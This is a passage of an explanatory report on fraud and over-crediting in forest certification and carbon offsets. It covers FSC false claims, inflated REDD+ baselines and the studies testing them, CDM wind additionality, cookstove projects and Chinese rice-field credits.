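In October 2025 Guillery made public his estimate that 20% to 30% of FSC claims had been false during his tenure, and said he had seen no sign of improvement. In a statement on 10 October, FSC (2025) replied that the estimate was outdated and lacked verified evidence. A senior FSC official told Mongabay anonymously that the true share was probably higher.

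Later that month Earthsight estimated that companies sell $10 billion to $30 billion of falsely labelled FSC goods a year. The analysis draws together FSC's own investigations, according to the press release, which Forest Machine Magazine published as *Fraud threatens collapse of world’s biggest wood sustainability watchdog*. Earthsight's reference list shows some of its methods, such as valuing charcoal at its price in British shops.

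Known cases make up only a small part of the total. Mongabay reports three examples from Earthsight, worth about $250 million together, and even the low estimate is 40 times larger. Guillery's percentages would give this range if certified goods sold for roughly $50 billion to $100 billion a year. But his figure is an estimate, and Mongabay could not verify Earthsight's. The evidence that false claims are a serious problem is much stronger than the evidence for any particular dollar figure.

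World Forest ID, a group that traces wood by its chemistry, tested 52 certified samples and found that 46% did not come from their stated origin. Earthsight calculated that the share among the 44 FSC samples was between 36% and 55%. The sample is too small to represent all FSC products.

Earthsight also noted that the certified forest area had fallen by 30% since 2022, when Russia and Belarus left the system, while the number of companies licensed to handle FSC wood had grown by 37%. This is weaker evidence, because a company can hold a certificate without selling certified wood.

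FSC responded to Earthsight's report by pointing to laboratory testing and to FSC Trace, a blockchain platform launched in May 2025, according to Wood Central's *Can Blockchain Stamp Out Fraud in Timber Supply Chains?* (2025). But FSC planned to require the platform only for supply chains it considered high risk, and testing can't tell certified wood from uncertified wood of the same species and country.

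FSC's members voted on a broader remedy at their General Assembly in Panama at the end of October. Motion 30, proposed by the British retailer Kingfisher and seconded by WWF, sought a volume-tracking system that every certified company would have to join. It needed a majority in each of FSC's environmental, social and economic chambers. The economic chamber, which represents companies, had voted down similar measures before.

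The motion passed this time (FSC, 2025). However, the version Mongabay saw shortly before the vote only starts a study of how to build the system, with a decision in 2028 on whether to adopt it. Earthsight had wanted adoption without a second vote. Jason Grant, who led WWF's work on the motion, argued that the change would burden certificate holders everywhere and that rushing it could break the system.

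After the assembly, FSC said a team would draw up a work plan and timeline for each motion that passed. Its board had already made system integrity a priority for 2026. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a motion to strengthen auditors' expertise, oversight and accountability, but FSC did not include it among the motions it announced as passed.

### Whether certification protects forests

Researchers estimate the effect of certification by comparing certified forests with similar uncertified ones, because scandals can't show how certified forests would have fared without it. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, matched forests in Mexico on characteristics such as terrain and compared how deforestation changed in each group after certification. They found no statistically detectable effect. One possible reason is that owners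 who seek certification already look after their forests, leaving little deforestation to prevent.

Other studies are more favourable to certification. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Zwerts and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, analysed 1.3 million camera-trap photos from 14 logging concessions in western equatorial Africa. They recorded more mammals in certified concessions than in non-certified ones, especially large species such as forest elephants and gorillas.

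None of these studies measures illegal logging directly, and loggers can break the law without clearing enough trees to register as deforestation. But the companies in all three regions were certified under the client-pays model, so the favourable results suggest that certification can have real benefits under that model.

### How far payment explains the failures

In its 2020 reply, FSC acknowledged the "inherent conflict of interest" in certification bodies being paid by their clients. It argued that its impartiality rules and accreditation address the problem, and that nobody had suggested an alternative that would work on a global scale.

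The best evidence that payment mattered comes from Siberia. Forest Certification's share of Russia's certified forest area grew from 10% in 2016 to 58% in 2019, and it was responsible for 21 of the 30 active certificates in Irkutsk. One of its auditors described Vilis as high-risk, but his superiors quickly overruled him. One would expect this if logging companies were choosing a lenient auditor. But a local firm could also have won clients with lower prices or better knowledge of the region, and its growth doesn't explain why the superiors overruled the auditor.

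In Ukraine, the auditors interpreted an ambiguous law in their clients' favour, much as the accountants did in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. But ASI, which accredits the auditors, accepted the same interpretation. The forestry enterprises don't hire ASI, although it does earn fees from the auditors. Unclear law and a misguided view of it may therefore explain the auditors' interpretation as much as the wish to keep a client does.

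Changing who paid the auditor would have done little about the Myanmar teak, because the certificate allowed companies to trade in uncertified wood. It would not have stopped the trader in the example either, because an auditor paid by FSC would still see only one company's invoices at a time, and the trader could hide the same two invoices. FSC's own voting rules did create a conflict of interest that helped keep this gap open, because they gave companies a veto over whether they had to report their volumes.

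## Inflated baselines in rainforest carbon projects

Rainforest carbon projects, known as REDD+ projects (short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), earn credits that depend on how much forest would have disappeared without them. That is harder to check than illegal logging, where an auditor can inspect stumps, permits and invoices. Verra had registered about 100 REDD+ projects by 2023.

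### How developers set a baseline

Verra's older rules let developers choose among several methodologies. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, describe four (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015) that followed the same broad procedure. The developer first drew a boundary around land that had been forest for at least ten years. It then chose a reference region that was supposed to face similar threats and used satellite images to measure how much forest people had cleared there over a past period. Finally, it fitted a model to that history and used it to project future losses in the project area.

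Each step left room for judgment. VM0006 and VM0015 required the reference region's exposure to the causes of deforestation to fall within 10% of the range found in the project, VM0007 allowed 20%, and VM0009 set no limit. Depending on the methodology, the developer could forecast clearing from its past average, its past trend or population growth.

A hypothetical project covers 100,000 hectares of forest, all between 5 and 20 hours' travel from the nearest town. Under a simplified version of the 20% rule, its reference region can contain forest between 4 and 24 hours away. The developer finds two regions that qualify. Most of the near region is 4 to 8 hours from a town, and it lost an average of 1% of its forest a year over the past decade. Most of the remote region is 16 to 24 hours away, and it lost an average of 0.4% a year.

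Clearing in the near region also sped up, from 0.55% in the first year to 1.45% in the tenth. If the developer extends that trend, the forecast for the next decade averages 2% a year. Suppose the project actually loses 200 hectares a year, each cleared hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and there is no leakage.

| Reference region | Model | Baseline loss per year | Loss avoided per year | Credits over ten years |
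|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Past average | 400 ha | 200 ha | 800,000 |
| Near | Past average | 1,000 ha | 800 ha | 3,200,000 |
| Near | Rising trend | 2,000 ha | 1,800 ha | 7,200,000 |

At validation, the VVB had to agree that the region fell within the permitted range, that the maps of past clearing were sound and that the methodology allowed the model. Any row of the table could meet these conditions. At verification, the VVB used satellite-visible forest loss, 200 hectares a year in this project, and subtracted it from a baseline that a VVB had already accepted. That baseline normally remained in force for ten years.

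Swinfield and colleagues found that reference regions were significantly more accessible and less forested than the projects. One Peruvian project's reference region lay just outside its boundary but took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, compared with 25.5 for the project. Forest covered 78% of the region and 95% of the project. Among 17 projects with mapped reference regions, those regions lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year while the projects were running, compared with 0.41% for forest that the researchers had matched more closely to the projects. That difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

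Kyle Holland, an auditor who reviewed VM0015 for Verra, warned that it would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and suggested an amendment. According to *The Carbon Con* (2023), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom SourceMaterial, Verra's final version let developers use either Holland's amendment or the original.

### Testing a baseline afterwards

Once a project has run for several years, researchers can test its baseline by comparing it with what happened to similar forest that had no project. One technique, the synthetic control, combines several unprotected sites into a stand-in for the project.

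Suppose a project area lost 100, 120 and 140 hectares of forest in the three years before the project began. Site X lost 50, 60 and 70 hectares in those years, and site Y lost 150, 180 and 210. The average of the two sites matches the project area's losses exactly, so it can serve as the synthetic control. If X then loses 60 hectares in a year and Y loses 140, the synthetic control loses 100. If the project area loses 70 hectares that year, the project has avoided the loss of 30. With a predicted baseline loss of 300 hectares, the developer would have claimed to avoid 230.

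In practice, researchers also choose and weight the sites by features such as slope and accessibility. They then run placebo tests, repeating the calculation for places that never had a project. If 30-hectare gaps are common there too, the project's gap could easily be due to chance.

Pixel matching compares much smaller areas, using satellite pixels about 30 metres across. Researchers pair each pixel sampled inside the project with a similar one outside it, in the same country and type of ecosystem, and compare how many pixels in each group lose their forest.

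Both techniques compare the project with other forest over the same years. If crop prices fall or the government cracks down on clearing, deforestation slows in the comparison forest too, whereas a baseline fixed in advance does not change. But both techniques can mislead if the project faced a threat that the comparison forest did not and that the researchers failed to measure.

### The first studies

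Thales West, who had worked as a project auditor, began testing baselines because he doubted their deforestation forecasts. In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, West, Börner and colleagues (2020) built synthetic controls for 12 projects from other rural properties in Brazil's land registry. Only four projects had consistently less deforestation than their controls. In placebo tests, only one of these gaps, at Maísa, was too large to attribute to chance. Even at Maísa, nearly 40% of the 50,000 credits issued by 2017 may not have represented real reductions.

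The baseline exceeded the forest loss in the synthetic control for 11 of the 12 projects. Brazil's sharp reduction in deforestation across the Amazon between 2004 and 2012 explains part of this gap, since even an honest forecast based on earlier years would have been too high.

That explanation fits less well in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia, none of which had seen a comparable national fall in deforestation. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) studied 27 projects in these countries in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*. Some projects had several sites, and the researchers could build usable controls for 26 sites. The preprint reported reduced deforestation at six of them. The version published in Science reported it at eight, according to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation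 Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*.

Eighteen of the projects had published enough data to estimate their credits. Their developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020. In the preprint, West and his co-authors estimated that 5.5 million of these, or about 6%, would represent real reductions. They suggested that developers may have read too much into alarming past trends, or may have deliberately inflated baselines to sell more credits, but they could not distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

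*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used pixel matching to assess 40 projects in nine countries and found that they had reduced deforestation by an average of 47% in their first five years (95% confidence interval 24% to 68%). Deforestation was lower than in the matched pixels at 34 of the 40 projects. But the matched pixels were losing only 0.36% of their forest a year, so there was little deforestation to prevent, and the 40 projects together saved about 67,000 hectares, or 0.8% of their area.

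A project can halve deforestation and still receive far too many credits. If the remote region in the table above gives the correct baseline, the forest would have lost 400 hectares a year without the project. It lost 200 with the project. A developer who used the near region's past average as the baseline would receive four times as many credits as the project had earned.

The two research teams disagreed, however, about the 12 Brazilian projects. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found less deforestation than in the comparison forest at 11 of them, while West and colleagues found less at only four. One likely reason is that Guizar-Coutiño's team counted only forest still standing when each project began, as Verra's rules do, while West's team compared whole properties.

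### The "more than 90%" figure

On 18 January 2023, The Guardian, Die Zeit and SourceMaterial published the results of a nine-month investigation. In its headline, The Guardian called more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits worthless.

The reporters started from estimates of avoided deforestation in two studies by West and his co-authors, the second still unpublished. They calculated how many credits each project should have received and compared that with the number it had received over the same period, according to Verra's database. SourceMaterial reports that 5.5 million of 95 million credits from 29 projects represented real reductions, so 94% did not. Only eight of the projects had reduced emissions. The headline applied the 94% figure, which came from fewer than a third of Verra's registered projects, to all of its rainforest credits.

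The reporters also calculated from the pixel study's data that, on average, 32 projects had overstated the deforestation they avoided by 406%, claiming about five times the real amount. Only six of the 32 had not overstated it. Even the study more favourable to the projects thus pointed to heavy over-crediting.

Some of the investigation's evidence concerned individual projects, such as one beside Lake Kariba in Zimbabwe. Its Swiss developer, South Pole, first estimated that the project would prevent 52 million tonnes of emissions, then raised the figure to 197 million. South Pole said it had originally made Verra's model more conservative and that Verra had ordered it to redo the calculation. Verra declined to comment on whether it had given that order.

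In Peru, Verra warned the developer Bosques Amazónicos that it could not leave out areas where nut harvesters had cut down trees. A few days later, according to the auditor's report, the developer and the auditor met and decided to take no further action. Verra did not change the number of credits and later blamed the warning on a "miscommunication".

Verra rejected the investigation's conclusions. It first argued that developers choose places under acute local threat, which a synthetic control may miss. In a longer technical review, it added that West and his co-authors had selected comparison sites by how much clearing took place around each project before it began. Verra reasoned that because a project must be fully forested at the start, its surroundings have usually seen little clearing, so the method would pick sites that were never in much danger. In the same review, Verra called the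 pixel study "moderately reliable" and criticised the reporters for ignoring the disagreement over Brazil.

Verra also objected that the reporters had not published their calculations, and that they had compared the pixel study's results with forecasts made before the projects began instead of with credits issued. The first objection has some force, because readers could not check why the reporters' total was 95 million credits when the two studies by West and his co-authors counted about 67 million issued by the projects whose credits they examined. Credits issued after the researchers' cut-off dates may explain the difference.

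David Antonioli, then Verra's chief executive, conceded to SourceMaterial that there is "a leap of faith" in creating a counterfactual. Verra's spokesman said it would be impossible to rescind old credits if the issuers had followed the rules of the time, and that the market should correct any over-crediting through prices.

### Technical critiques and replies

Later that year, in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the six-country study to be retracted or heavily revised. The critics had a stake in the matter, since the lead author worked for a forest-mapping company and another author belonged to a Verra advisory group. But their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

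They argued first that the satellite data hid much of the projects' benefit. Suppose the data detect a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly mark a share *f* of standing forest as cleared. A site of area *A* that really lost *D* hectares then appears to have lost *dD* + *f*(*A* − *D*). Subtracting a project's apparent loss from that of a control of the same size gives

measured benefit = (*d* − *f*) × true benefit

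For wet tropical forest, the dataset's creators estimated *d* at 0.83 and *f* at 0.002, which makes the measured benefit about 17% too low. For drier African countries, Mitchard and colleagues took values of 0.19 and 0.08 from another study. Those values make the measured benefit 89% too low, so an effective project in Zambia could appear to have nearly no benefit.

The critics also found that some projects were poorly matched with their comparison sites. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo protected dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison sites were mostly savanna. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, yet none of the comparison sites was in a concession. When the critics applied stricter tests of whether each control had tracked its project before the start date, 24 of 30 failed. Dropping one step in the selection of comparison sites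 reversed the result at seven project sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

The calculation errors that Mitchard and colleagues reported matter less than the poor matches, which cast doubt on the estimates for individual projects and which no simple correction can repair. The six-country study had compared real reductions with the credits that developers forecast, rather than the smaller number that Verra issued, and had used project baselines that included clearing from before the projects began. Mitchard and colleagues calculated that correcting both errors would raise the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Allowing for the 17% satellite error as well would bring it to about 12%.

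West later joined Swinfield and others in answering the complaint about satellite data. In 36 project areas, a European Union dataset showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' own reports, though the difference was not significant under a broader definition of forest. If the public data were missing clearing that developers' maps picked up, the EU figure should have been lower. This is only a partial answer, because the six-country study had used a different dataset, but it is a better defence of the pixel-matching studies, which used the EU data.

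Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested Verra's argument about local threats more directly in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*. They asked how strong an unmeasured threat would have to be to justify what developers had claimed. Such a threat would have to affect both where deforestation happens and where developers put projects. They used accessibility, the strongest factor they had measured, as the benchmark.

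Of the 23 projects the researchers could test, five had claimed less than the researchers' estimate. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would justify the claims of five more, for a total of 10. One twice as strong would bring the total to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. The researchers knew of no factor that strong. Verra's argument could therefore justify the claims of some projects, but not those with the largest discrepancies.

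### Partial benefits

Newer estimates allow for more real benefits than the 2023 headline did. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, applied synthetic controls to 52 projects, dividing some into several units. According to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works, 32% of the 66 units had significantly less deforestation than their controls, while 17% had more. The 48 projects with public credit data had issued up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022. The researchers estimated that avoided deforestation backed 13.2% of the tradable credits.

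The 2026 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues gives a higher estimate of the share of claimed savings that was real, roughly a quarter. Its 23 projects claimed to have saved about 123,000 hectares, 3.9 times the researchers' estimate of 32,000. Two of the projects accounted for about half of the claimed savings.

Swinfield and colleagues pooled six evaluations covering 44 projects. Thirty-six of the projects had reduced deforestation, but the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. In total, developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a confidence interval of 5.4 to 26.5. Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio fell to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had saved more forest than their developers had claimed.

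These six results are only partly independent, because the evaluations share satellite data and several authors, and the pooled study includes the results of West, Tang and Guizar-Coutiño. But Tang's team was separate from the others and reached a similar conclusion about the scale of over-crediting.

In the pooled study, researchers also looked for the source of the excess, using 17 projects with enough data. Developers claimed to have avoided a median loss of 0.95% of the forest a year, while the researchers estimated 0.18%. Using the developers' figures for clearing inside the projects raised the researchers' estimate only to 0.20%. Replacing the matched forest with the developers' reference regions raised it to 0.64%, an increase equal to 57% of the excess. Adjusting for differences between satellite maps lowered it to 0.35%. The researchers attributed the remaining gap, equal to 78%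 of the excess, to the models that developers used to project future losses.

The shares add up to more than 100% because the satellite adjustment is subtracted from them. That adjustment is the weakest step, since developers had not reported how much clearing their maps showed in the reference regions and the researchers had to infer it. Without it, the models would account for about 40% of the excess. Either way, most of the over-crediting came from choices developers made when they set the baseline, and little came from misreporting what happened inside the project.

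### Baselines from jurisdiction-wide data

Verra had already shortened the life of a baseline from ten years to six, with an exception for Peru. In late 2023 it released VM0048, a methodology meant to replace the older ones. Under it, Verra sets the baselines, which developers used to set themselves.

The calculation starts with the average yearly deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, over the previous five or six years. A risk map then divides the expected loss among the jurisdiction's forests according to how close they are to past clearing. In *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD*, Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, compares this to slicing a pie.

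Suppose a state has been losing 20,000 hectares a year and the map assigns 1.5% of that to the hypothetical project described earlier. The project's baseline is then 300 hectares a year. Since it actually loses 200, it earns 40,000 credits a year, compared with 320,000 using the near region's past average. The developer can't get more credits by finding another reference region, and the independent firms that supply the data have no direct financial stake in how many credits result. Calyx Global expects VM0048 to produce significantly more reliable credits, but notes that it does not cover planned deforestation, where an owner claims it would otherwise have cleared its own land.

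But VM0048 still forecasts deforestation from historical data. If Verra had used it in Brazil just before the government's crackdown, every project in a state would have had a baseline that was too high. West and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that baselines set by governments would have this problem because they would rely on the same kind of data. Swinfield and colleagues report that actual deforestation in jurisdictions without a program has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Random errors would tend to cancel out across jurisdictions, but if jurisdictions joined mainly when they expected deforestation to fall, their baselines would be too high on average.

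The rollout has been slow. Verra published provisional maps for three Brazilian states in December 2024 but postponed the final versions and the maps for Peru, Colombia and other countries, according to Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines*. The first final maps, for two Brazilian states, came out in June 2025 (Carbon Pulse, *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions*, 2025). The first credits were only about to be issued in April 2026, according to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026). Verra scheduled several more maps for later in 2026, including one for Papua New Guinea (*REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*). The studies above all tested the older methodologies, and researchers will need several years of deforestation data to test VM0048 in the same way.

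Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only after comparing each project with matched forest over the same years. Verra already uses a version of this method for some projects that change how owners manage their forests. Using it for REDD+ would remove the need for a forecast, but developers would no longer know in advance how many credits a given reduction in clearing would earn, which could put off investors. West and colleagues also warned in 2023 that someone could deliberately damage the comparison forest to make a project look better, and that a long-running project might outlast any suitable comparison forest.

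## Over-crediting in energy, cookstove and rice projects

The auditor of a rainforest project has to accept a forecast of deforestation. Other carbon projects depend on different estimates, such as how much profit a wind farm would make, how often families use a new stove, or how farmers watered their rice before the project began. Some of these estimates are easier to check than others, but all three kinds have led to worthless credits.

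### The investment test for wind and hydropower

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is the United Nations offset system created under the Kyoto Protocol. It let industrialised countries meet part of their climate targets with credits from projects in developing countries. Wind and hydropower account for about half of its credits.

A meter records how much electricity these plants produce, and the developer multiplies that by the estimated emissions per unit of electricity from the power plants they displace. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, judged this calculation largely suitable for wind farms. They were much more critical of how developers tried to show that the plants would not have been built without credits.

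Most developers used an investment test, which required them to show that a project's internal rate of return (IRR) without credits fell below a benchmark. The IRR is the yearly return a project earns on the money invested in it, and the benchmark is the minimum return that would make the project attractive. Most developers also reported that credits would lift the IRR above the benchmark, though the rules did not require this.

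Suppose a wind farm costs €100 million and will earn €9.4 million a year, after running costs, for 20 years. Its IRR is about 7%, below the 8% benchmark that nearly all Chinese wind projects used. Selling 100,000 credits a year at €10 each would add €1 million a year and raise the IRR to 8.3%, so the project looks additional. But if the farm would earn €10.2 million a year from electricity, it would clear 8% without credits, and none of the credits would represent a real emissions reduction. The auditor therefore has to judge whether a 20-year income forecast is 8% too low.

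Cames and colleagues reviewed 29 randomly selected projects and found that more than 80% of the audit reports confirmed that the auditor had checked some or all of the key assumptions behind these forecasts. Over 80% of developers provided detailed data, compared with fewer than half in a 2007 sample. But the auditor could seldom tell whether the developer had used the same figures when deciding to invest. Some developers reported preparing one analysis for the CDM and another for lenders. Verra's main program requires developers to declare that their information is true, but the CDM did not.

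To account for uncertainty, the rules required developers to vary important assumptions, typically by up to 10%. In the example, cutting the construction cost by 5% raises the IRR to 7.6%, and increasing income by 4% raises it to 7.5%. Neither change alone reaches the benchmark, but together they bring the IRR to 8.1%. None of the developers in the sample tested changing two assumptions at once.

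Developers could also choose what credit price to assume. Among Chinese wind projects, the stated return with credits was very often just above the 8% benchmark and rarely just below it. About 70 projects with low returns reached the benchmark by assuming credit prices as high as €17, compared with a median of €10 across the CDM. Over half of the Vietnamese hydropower projects that Cames and colleagues examined would have missed their benchmarks at €10. Projects that couldn't reach the benchmark may never have applied, which would explain some of the clustering, but not why the weaker projects assumed higher prices.

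The 8% benchmark came from Chinese government rules of 2002 and 2003, and it is unclear whether real investors used it. The state also controlled electricity prices, and a lower tariff made a wind farm less profitable and therefore more likely to pass the test, even if the government was determined to see it built. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), auditors accepted large Chinese wind and hydropower projects as additional although many already had state-backed finance and benefited from renewable energy mandates.

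Hydropower was also common long before the CDM. China added 11 gigawatts of it in 2005 with no CDM projects, yet CDM projects made up 29% of the hydropower capacity the country added from 2005 to 2012. Some of those dams may have needed the money from carbon credits, but auditors could not reliably identify them with the test.

Cames and colleagues concluded that 85% of the CDM projects they covered, and 73% of the credits those projects could supply from 2013 to 2020, had a low likelihood of representing emission reductions that were additional and not overestimated. Only 2% of projects and 7% of credits had a high likelihood. These figures are based on expert ratings of whole project types, not measurements of individual projects. Wind and hydropower make up 77% of the projects, so the 85% mostly reflects the ratings of those two types.

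IETA (2017), the emissions trading industry's association, replied in a letter that the CDM's benefits far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had steadily improved. Cames and colleagues had acknowledged that its rules were better and that it had benefits such as technology transfer. But they found that the CDM as a whole had not improved, partly because it had shifted towards projects with other sources of income, which are less likely to depend on credits. The case against Chinese wind credits is strong, but Cames and colleagues also cited one study that found the CDM had done more to spread wind power in China than falling costs or industrial policy had.

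### Indian wind farms

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) tested additionality without relying on profit forecasts. They looked for wind farms that received CDM credits even though a less attractive farm nearby was built without them. If investors built the worse farm without credits, they would very likely have built the better one without them too.

The researchers compared wind farms completed in the same Indian state and year, which faced the same policies and market conditions. They counted a CDM farm as clearly non-additional if it was larger, windier and closer to a grid connection than at least one farm without credits. A larger farm spreads its fixed costs over more turbines, more wind means more electricity to sell, and a shorter connection costs less to build and loses less power.

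One such farm is the 91.8-megawatt one at Jangi in Gujarat. In the same year, 2011, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits at Surajbari, ten miles away. The Surajbari site was expected to deliver about 5% less power per megawatt installed and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Of the 1,346 wind farms in the data, 476 had registered for CDM credits. Calel and colleagues classified 257 of these as clearly non-additional, and those 257 accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind projects. These figures are minimums, because the method can't detect a non-additional farm unless a worse one was built in the same state and year. A lottery would have given fewer credits to non-additional farms.

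Surajbari might still have been the better investment for some reason missing from the data. To test for this, the researchers repeated the comparison among farms that shared a village, a turbine manufacturer or a type of developer. They found that a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it were almost perfectly correlated with both a project's need for credits and the CDM's decisions.

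If buyers used the 52% of credits to justify their own emissions, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. The other CDM farms could have made up for this only if they had cut emissions by 2.12 tonnes for every credit they received. That would mean they had also prompted others to build half of India's wind capacity outside the CDM, which seems unlikely.

Calel and colleagues also extrapolate from India to the whole CDM and estimate 6.1 billion tonnes of approved credits without real reductions. This figure is much weaker because the CDM also includes projects that destroy industrial gases or capture methane from landfills. These projects often earn little except from credits, and Cames and colleagues considered them more likely to be additional.

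Besides passing an audit, each Indian farm needed approval from a national authority, which assessed it first, and from the CDM's Executive Board, which made the final decision. Calel and colleagues think the Indian authorities favoured large farms in good locations because these contributed most to development goals, and that the board had limited power and resources to reject projects that countries submitted. Both factors probably led to more credits going to the farms that needed them least.

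### What counts as a saved tonne of firewood

Cookstove projects give or sell families stoves that burn less wood, or that run on a cleaner fuel. Nobody doubts that an efficient stove can save wood. The difficulty is working out how much it saves in thousands of kitchens. For a wood-burning stove, a simplified version of the calculation is

credits = stoves distributed × share in use × share of cooking done on them × wood saved per stove × non-renewable share × emissions per tonne of wood

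The non-renewable share is the fraction of the wood people cut that forests don't grow back. If new trees replace the wood a family burns, they reabsorb the carbon dioxide it released, so burning less of that wood earns no credit for carbon dioxide. An auditor can't determine this share by visiting a kitchen, because it depends on how fast the surrounding forests grow and how much wood everyone takes from them.

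Small exaggerations compound because the quantities used to calculate credits are multiplied together. Suppose a developer distributes 10,000 stoves, and each tonne of non-renewable wood releases 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the developer overstates four of the quantities by 40% each, the project would receive about 3.8 times as many credits as it should.

| Quantity | Developer's figure | True figure |
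|---|---|---|
| Share of stoves in use | 84% | 60% |
| Share of cooking done on them | 98% | 70% |
| Wood saved per fully used stove each year | 2.8 tonnes | 2.0 tonnes |
| Non-renewable share of the wood | 70% | 50% |
| Credits per year | 24,200 | 6,300 |

The project receives 3.8 times as many credits as it should, but none of the developer's four figures looks absurd, so an auditor who considers each one separately could easily accept them all.

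Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries. These projects accounted for 40% of all credits issued under the five methodologies the paper covered. Where developers had relied on weak surveys or outdated default values, the researchers substituted figures from published studies. They repeated the calculation many times with different plausible values to allow for uncertainty.

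The study estimated that the projects had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 11.5. Of 26.7 million credits, only about 2.9 million represented real reductions. Even that figure may be too high, because the study did not test whether the projects were additional.

Overstating the non-renewable share was the largest source of over-crediting and alone inflated the total by a factor of 1.7. Developers' figures averaged three times the published estimates. Better estimates had been available for eight years, but every project used a higher value, either a default or the result of a CDM tool. The methodologies allowed these values, so auditors had no grounds to object.

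Stove use was easier to check, but the methods for checking it were poor. Under one CDM methodology, the standard survey asked households whether they had used the new stove in the past week or month. If they answered yes, the developer could count them as using it for the entire crediting period of one to two years, with a discount if they also reported using the old stove. The surveyors worked for the developer, and people who have just received a stove may not want to admit that they have stopped using it.

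The difference from independent research was large. Developers reported that families used 86% of the stoves and cooked 98% of their meals on them, compared with 58% and 52% in published studies. They also reported that families cooked only 2% of meals on their old stoves, whereas published studies put the figure at 68%. (The last two figures can add up to more than 100% because families sometimes use both stoves for the same meal.)

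Some methodologies require a kitchen test, in which staff weigh a household's fuel over several days. This is better than asking people to recall how much they used, but households may use the new stove more while someone is watching. The most reliable method is to record fuel use with meters or sales receipts. Projects using Gold Standard's metered methodology were over-credited by a factor of only 1.5, though the sample had three such projects and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 2.4. Much of the remaining excess comes from an inflated non-renewable share, which metering can't correct.

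Some errors gave developers too few credits. CDM methodologies calculated emissions as if families would otherwise have burned fossil fuels. Errors in emission factors alone would have reduced the projects' credits to 0.6 times the correct number. The averages for all the individual factors multiply to about 4.6, well below 9.2, probably because several large errors tended to occur in the same projects.

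A randomised trial in India found the same problem in one CDM-approved project. The researchers gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no statistically significant difference in wood use between those households and the rest. Forty percent of the families with new stoves kept using their old ones, and some may have cooked more because the new stove made cooking cheaper. The trial was too small to rule out a modest saving.

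Cookstove specialists largely accepted the finding that credits were inflated. In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* (2024), Roth, Masera and two colleagues agreed that many projects were issuing too many credits and that the methodologies needed improvement. They were more concerned about the remedy proposed by Gill-Wiehl and colleagues, who wanted carbon markets to fund only stoves clean enough to protect health, such as those burning gas or ethanol. Families with these stoves have to keep buying fuel.

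The rules have become stricter. In 2022 a CDM panel cut the default amount of firewood needed to make a tonne of charcoal from six tonnes to four, and raised the assumed efficiency of traditional wood stoves from 10% to 15%. Verra introduced a new cookstove methodology, VM0050, in 2024, and the ICVCM approved it in 2025. The 51 projects all used earlier rules, so the 9.2 figure does not apply to credits issued under VM0050.

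### Drained rice fields in China

Microbes in flooded rice fields produce methane when the waterlogged soil has no oxygen. Draining a field for part of the season lets oxygen in and reduces the methane. Carbon projects in China claimed credits for introducing this practice to farmers who had supposedly kept their fields flooded.

Suppose a project covers 1,000 hectares of rice. A continuously flooded hectare releases methane equivalent to 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a season, and draining halves this. The developer claims 4,000 credits. If farmers were already draining 900 of the hectares, the project changed only the other 100 and should receive 400 credits.

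According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability in the Voluntary Carbon Market* (2025), the irrigation techniques were already widely used in China, so the projects were not additional. In August 2024, after a review of more than a year, Verra rejected 37 of them and took action against their auditors.

An auditor who visited after a project had started could not have told from the drained fields alone whether draining them was a new practice. But the baseline depended largely on what farmers had done in earlier years, which was much easier to establish than how much forest would be lost in the future without a project. The auditors could have asked farmers and local agricultural officials, or consulted research on how Chinese farmers grow rice.

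### Estimates across project types

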